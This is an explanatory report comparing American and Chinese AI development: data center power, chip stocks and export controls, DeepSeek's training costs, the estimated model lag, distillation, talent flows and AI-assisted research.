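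Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 article, listed in its *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky expects that the United States will probably supply enough, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford gas turbines, solar panels and batteries. For example, xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center into operation in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines.

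Other companies are copying xAI. The research firm Cleanview identified 46 projects to build private power plants for data centers, 90% of them announced in 2025, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*. SemiAnalysis expects well over half of new American data centers to get their power this way from 2028. Meta is designing an Ohio campus that will never connect to the PJM grid. At many sites, it has also saved money by omitting backup generators and aiming for only 99% uptime, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. In December 2025, federal regulators ordered PJM to let data centers locate at existing power plants, potentially without waiting for new transmission lines, as Latitude Media reported.

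But private power plants have problems too. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. AI data centers' power use also swings quickly and widely, which gas plants can't easily match without batteries. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory disease, spiked near xAI's first Colossus data center after the company installed its turbines. Complaints about pollution could make the next site harder to permit, and the New Mexico case shows that a private plant may still need a new pipeline.

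American companies can also get more compute by building abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing in Abu Dhabi, but this exposes the compute to other risks. IFP wants the most advanced clusters to stay in the United States, partly because American intelligence agencies can respond to cyberattacks on them there. War is another risk in the Gulf. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the AI buildout, though it could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment.

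Power could become a harder limit as training runs grow. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each, while the largest American power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts. Companies could train one model across several data centers linked by fiber-optic cable. Epoch AI has analyzed how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

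### Are data centers late, and are chips idle?

In April 2026 Bloomberg published figures from the research firm Sightline Climate suggesting that American companies were building only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts of data centers due that year. Other outlets then claimed that half of the year's capacity faced delay or cancellation. The claim was still circulating in July, when *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) covered it.

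Knuhtsen and colleagues think the claim is badly wrong. Their satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centers that the large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that companies rent. They say most of the cancelled projects were little more than press releases. In Texas, for example, developers had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and so benefits from discrediting others, but checking each site is a better method than adding up announcements.

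Many delays have little to do with electricity. The AI cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts running in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25, because suppliers delivered late and the equipment took longer to install than expected.

The outlook for 2027 is less clear. TechNews' *電力爆危機 美規劃明年落成的資料中心 6 成未開工* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in June that work hadn't started on 60% of the American data centers due for completion in 2027. Some could still open on time, since Nebius's first 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months, but that was unusually fast.

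There is less evidence that chips are standing idle. Nadella didn't say how many idle chips Microsoft had, and his remark is now a year old. A large and growing stock of unused chips would be a sign that power had become the tighter limit. There is better evidence from 2026 that power slows down individual sites while the country as a whole builds at a record pace.

### What abundant power does for China

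Visitors to China's AI hubs in 2025 found that people there "treated energy availability as a given", in the words of the technology analyst Rui Ma, quoted in Roytburg (2025), *AI experts return from China stunned*. The available energy makes AI computing possible on a large scale, as at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the campus's compute. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on each building, because the amount of heat the units can remove shows how much power the computers inside can use. They excluded one part of the campus that had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapor above a cooling tower and signs of moving fans suggested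 that three of the four were operating.

The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. They estimate that the three buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equal to 81,000 H100s (with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000).

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has about 7% as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Even at the upper end of the estimate, it would have about an eighth as much. Horinger's fourth building should start operating in December 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, after a fifth building opens.

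Cheap electricity helps China use inefficient chips, but the savings are small. The computers in the three buildings draw about 170 megawatts, which would cost roughly $120 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $6.4 billion. If better chips did the same work with half the electricity, Huawei would save only about $60 million a year. Chinese companies benefit more from being able to get power for a large site without waiting years for it.

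They still have to fill the site with chips. DeepSeek plans a one-gigawatt data center in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, according to Forkast. With as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, it would need about 476,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand already exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

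China's electricity would become a much bigger advantage if China could make or buy many more chips. More Chinese memory could start to ease the shortage around 2028, and Huawei's stacked chips could help from 2030. China would probably have little trouble powering the additional chips. It added about 109 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, not counting wind and solar, which is slightly more than Epoch AI projects all American AI data centers could need in 2030.

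## Can talent and better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

China has the electricity to run far more AI chips than it can get, so its developers have a strong reason to do more with each chip. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, seemed to show how much more they could do when it released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and DeepSeek reported training it for less than $6 million.

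### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed for China with slower links between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months on that cluster, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

This cost covers only the final run. It leaves out earlier research and the test runs that DeepSeek used to choose its architecture, algorithms and data. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) says the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's compute. At that ratio, V3 would have needed at least $28 million of compute. DeepSeek also had many more chips than it used for V3. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, before the controls (Fortune, 2025). Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed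 that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

Two techniques saved much of the compute. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or fragment of a word). A router picks eight of 256 small "experts" to process each token. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens, so using all 671 billion would have taken about 18 times as much compute, though it would probably have produced a better model.

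The other technique, latent attention, saves memory. As a model writes, it keeps a record of the earlier text to avoid processing that text again. V3 compresses this record by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). This saving is especially useful in a country short of fast memory.

V3 was efficient, but standard formulas roughly predict the computing time it needed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used them to estimate the chip-hours needed to train a model of V3's size and got 2.5 million, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

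Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's V3 is better evidence that the first export controls were too loose than that strict ones can't work. In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a reasoning model, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Many people concluded that export controls had failed. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) still describes DeepSeek's breakthrough as a demonstration that Chinese companies could compete with Silicon Valley's best despite the restrictions.

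RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a shortage can leave China able to train a good model but less able to experiment, support many AI companies and serve users. Efficiency gains also help the United States, which has more chips, and DeepSeek made its own gains easier to copy by publishing its methods. RAND's conclusion has held up better, and the people who run Chinese labs mostly agree with it.

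### What Chinese lab leaders say about chips

Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. Lin said serving customers used most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Zhipu's Tang Jie warned at the same event that the gap might be widening.

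The most detailed account comes from the leaked minutes and transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors, which spread online in July 2026. Citing the minutes, Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to compute. DeepSeek estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power. Liang said the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one that size even if all the funding it had just raised, over $7 billion, went to compute.

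Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed any of this, and Bloomberg had not verified the transcript when it reported on it. The English version in The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, is a translation of an unofficial recording. The meeting almost certainly happened, because Liu (2026) described it in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* a month before the leak. Some of the themes also match other reporting, but the specific numbers are less certain. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported in May that Liang had told investors research would come before profit. Two people told The Information that Liang wanted to train on more Chinese chips (*DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). DeepSeek then paused a second funding round, partly because the coverage frustrated Liang, according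 to Fan and Li.

Cunningham checked Liang's reported claim that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That four-to-one ratio is reasonable for inference, but Cunningham estimates that for training a frontier model, Nvidia's GB300 is worth eight to ten Huawei chips. DeepSeek still seems to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important training runs. It may also have had chips that it couldn't publicly acknowledge, since ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlights a remark that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

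According to the transcript, DeepSeek was also short of high-quality labelled data, an exception to Liang's claim that everything comes down to compute. Half of the company's core researchers were working on labelling, and Liang said the shortage would take time to fix however much money or hardware DeepSeek had.

### How large a lag should the compute gap cause?

Chinese models are closer to American ones than Liang's estimate suggests, at least among publicly available models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, calculated from a broad set of benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that the best models with downloadable weights, most of them Chinese, were six to seven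 months behind.

Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted these were safe to release. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is therefore probably longer than three months, though nobody outside the labs can measure it.

The compute gap seems to predict a much longer lag. Suppose two labs know the same methods but one has eight times as much compute. Eight is between Rhodium Group's estimate of six or seven for the two countries and the figure of nine in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought. The smaller lab can match the larger one's current model once algorithms become eight times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year, this takes log 8 ÷ log 3 = 1.9 years, or about 23 months.

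| Compute gap | Lag if efficiency triples each year | Lag if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart, by Parrack's estimate) | 14 months | 7 months |
| 8 times (roughly the two countries) | 23 months | 11 months |
| 20 times (American leaders and DeepSeek, by the leaked minutes) | 33 months | 16 months |

The tripling is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That rate is probably too slow for 2026. In November, the evaluator METR calculated from OpenAI's records that pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text) had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If algorithmic efficiency sped up by the same factor, an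 eightfold gap in compute would equal only about three months of algorithmic progress.

That matches Raschka's figure, probably by coincidence. Loss also falls when a company trains on more compute or better data, so METR's figure doesn't measure efficiency alone. A faster rate shortens the lag only if Chinese labs get the same improvements, and any that OpenAI keeps secret make the lag longer.

### Why Chinese models are so close

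Published methods are a popular explanation for the shorter lag. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances spread quickly between the two countries and that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot's Kimi K2 is strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency. This is probably right, but the 23-month estimate is already based on both labs knowing the same methods. The lag would be even longer if they didn't, so something else has to explain why it is shorter than 23 months.

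Rented chips have a similar problem, because Rhodium Group's ratio already includes them. Smuggling could explain a little more. If the number of smuggled chips were 1.5 million rather than ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000, the national gap would shrink from about sevenfold to about fivefold, but the predicted lag would still be around 18 months at the slower rate.

The way each country divides its compute may matter more. Several American labs share the American total, and much of it runs models for customers. Parrack's estimate of a 3.5-fold gap between individual labs would cut the predicted lag to 14 months. But Chinese compute is divided too. Liang complained in the transcript that China had far too many companies building models, while the United States had perhaps three. Lin's remark suggests that inference is at least as heavy a burden on Chinese labs.

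Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, differs from the other explanations because it lets a follower benefit from the leader's compute. DeepSeek used it internally to pass R1's reasoning skills to V3. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of having over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, so reliance on distillation seems to vary a lot between labs. Anthropic competes with all three labs, but it is also one of the few organizations that can see the traffic.

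Chinese developers have also adapted their models to their hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a competent model well short of the frontier, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible. He estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train a model like K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days. A lab with fewer or weaker chips can still train a good model, but it has time for fewer attempts.

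Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. Distillation and the labs' unreleased models probably account for much of the difference between the predicted and measured lags, since neither depends on how much compute China has.

### Early evidence from the November restrictions

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that in November 2026 the US government restricted remote access to chips while American labs cracked down on distillation. Together, these changes test how much Chinese labs depended on remote access and distillation, but the effects of each change will be hard to separate.

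Moonshot mainly rents its compute overseas. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later, according to a Reuters report cited by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. Lim (2026) writes in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that DeepSeek reportedly began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for free users.

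Moonshot's forecast is the most informative of these because it specifically concerns the loss of rented chips. Zhipu was probably running late already, since the model was due in November and the rule took effect only on November 19. DeepSeek's limits show that compute is scarce, but growing demand could have caused them without any new rule.

### Where top researchers train and work

China has plenty of researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and counted roughly the top fifth as top-tier. It classified them by where they earned their first degree and where they worked.

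| Share of top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The United States still employed the most top-tier researchers, but it relied heavily on people from China, who made up slightly more of that group than Americans did. Most of them seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up 100 top Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025.

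The newer generation of researchers has less reason to leave China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the careers of more than 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek's papers. Over half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had gone back. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That figure covers arrivals from every country and doesn't mean that the United States is losing researchers overall.

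Both governments have adopted policies that tend to keep Chinese researchers in China. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The *Wall Street Journal* reported earlier that year that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

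But a shortage of chips can make it harder to attract researchers, who need chips to find out whether their ideas work. DeepSeek lets employees spend about half their time on their own projects, but only while it has spare compute. A lab with more chips can let researchers run more experiments, which may matter to ambitious ones as much as pay does. This is one way to understand Liang's claim that the compute gap causes the talent gap. Liang also thinks any general shortage of AI workers will pass in two or three years, because people can be trained quickly. That is plausible for engineers, but experience of very large training runs is harder to get in a country that can run few of them.

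### When compute can do the research

AI that can do research makes it easier for talent and compute to substitute for each other. A lab with more chips can run more copies of a model to write code, propose experiments and analyze results, which adds to its research labor. According to the transcript, Liang told investors that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help build the one after it.

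Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times a Chinese lab's compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't split all their work into parts that run at the same time. These figures are consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute, in which case a lab would need four times the chips to go twice as fast.

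The estimate assumes that both labs have equally capable AI. If the American lab's internal models are better, its advantage should be larger. Epoch AI's work on parallelization gives a reason to expect a smaller advantage. Only so much research can usefully happen in parallel, partly because a month-long experiment takes a month however many AIs are available. If that limit rises more slowly than the number of AIs doing research, adding more of them will help little.

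Extra compute is also useful outside research. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about ten times as many "AI employees". Parrack shows how this advantage could grow, using an example in which the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China puts half a unit into research and one American lab matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American labs each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

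China's large supply of researchers therefore helps most while people still do most of the research. An American lab working 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab would do almost 23 months of the Chinese lab's work in a year. This would add nearly 11 months to its lead if its discoveries stayed secret. Parrack doubts they would, because American labs are not on track to protect their models and methods from a foreign government.
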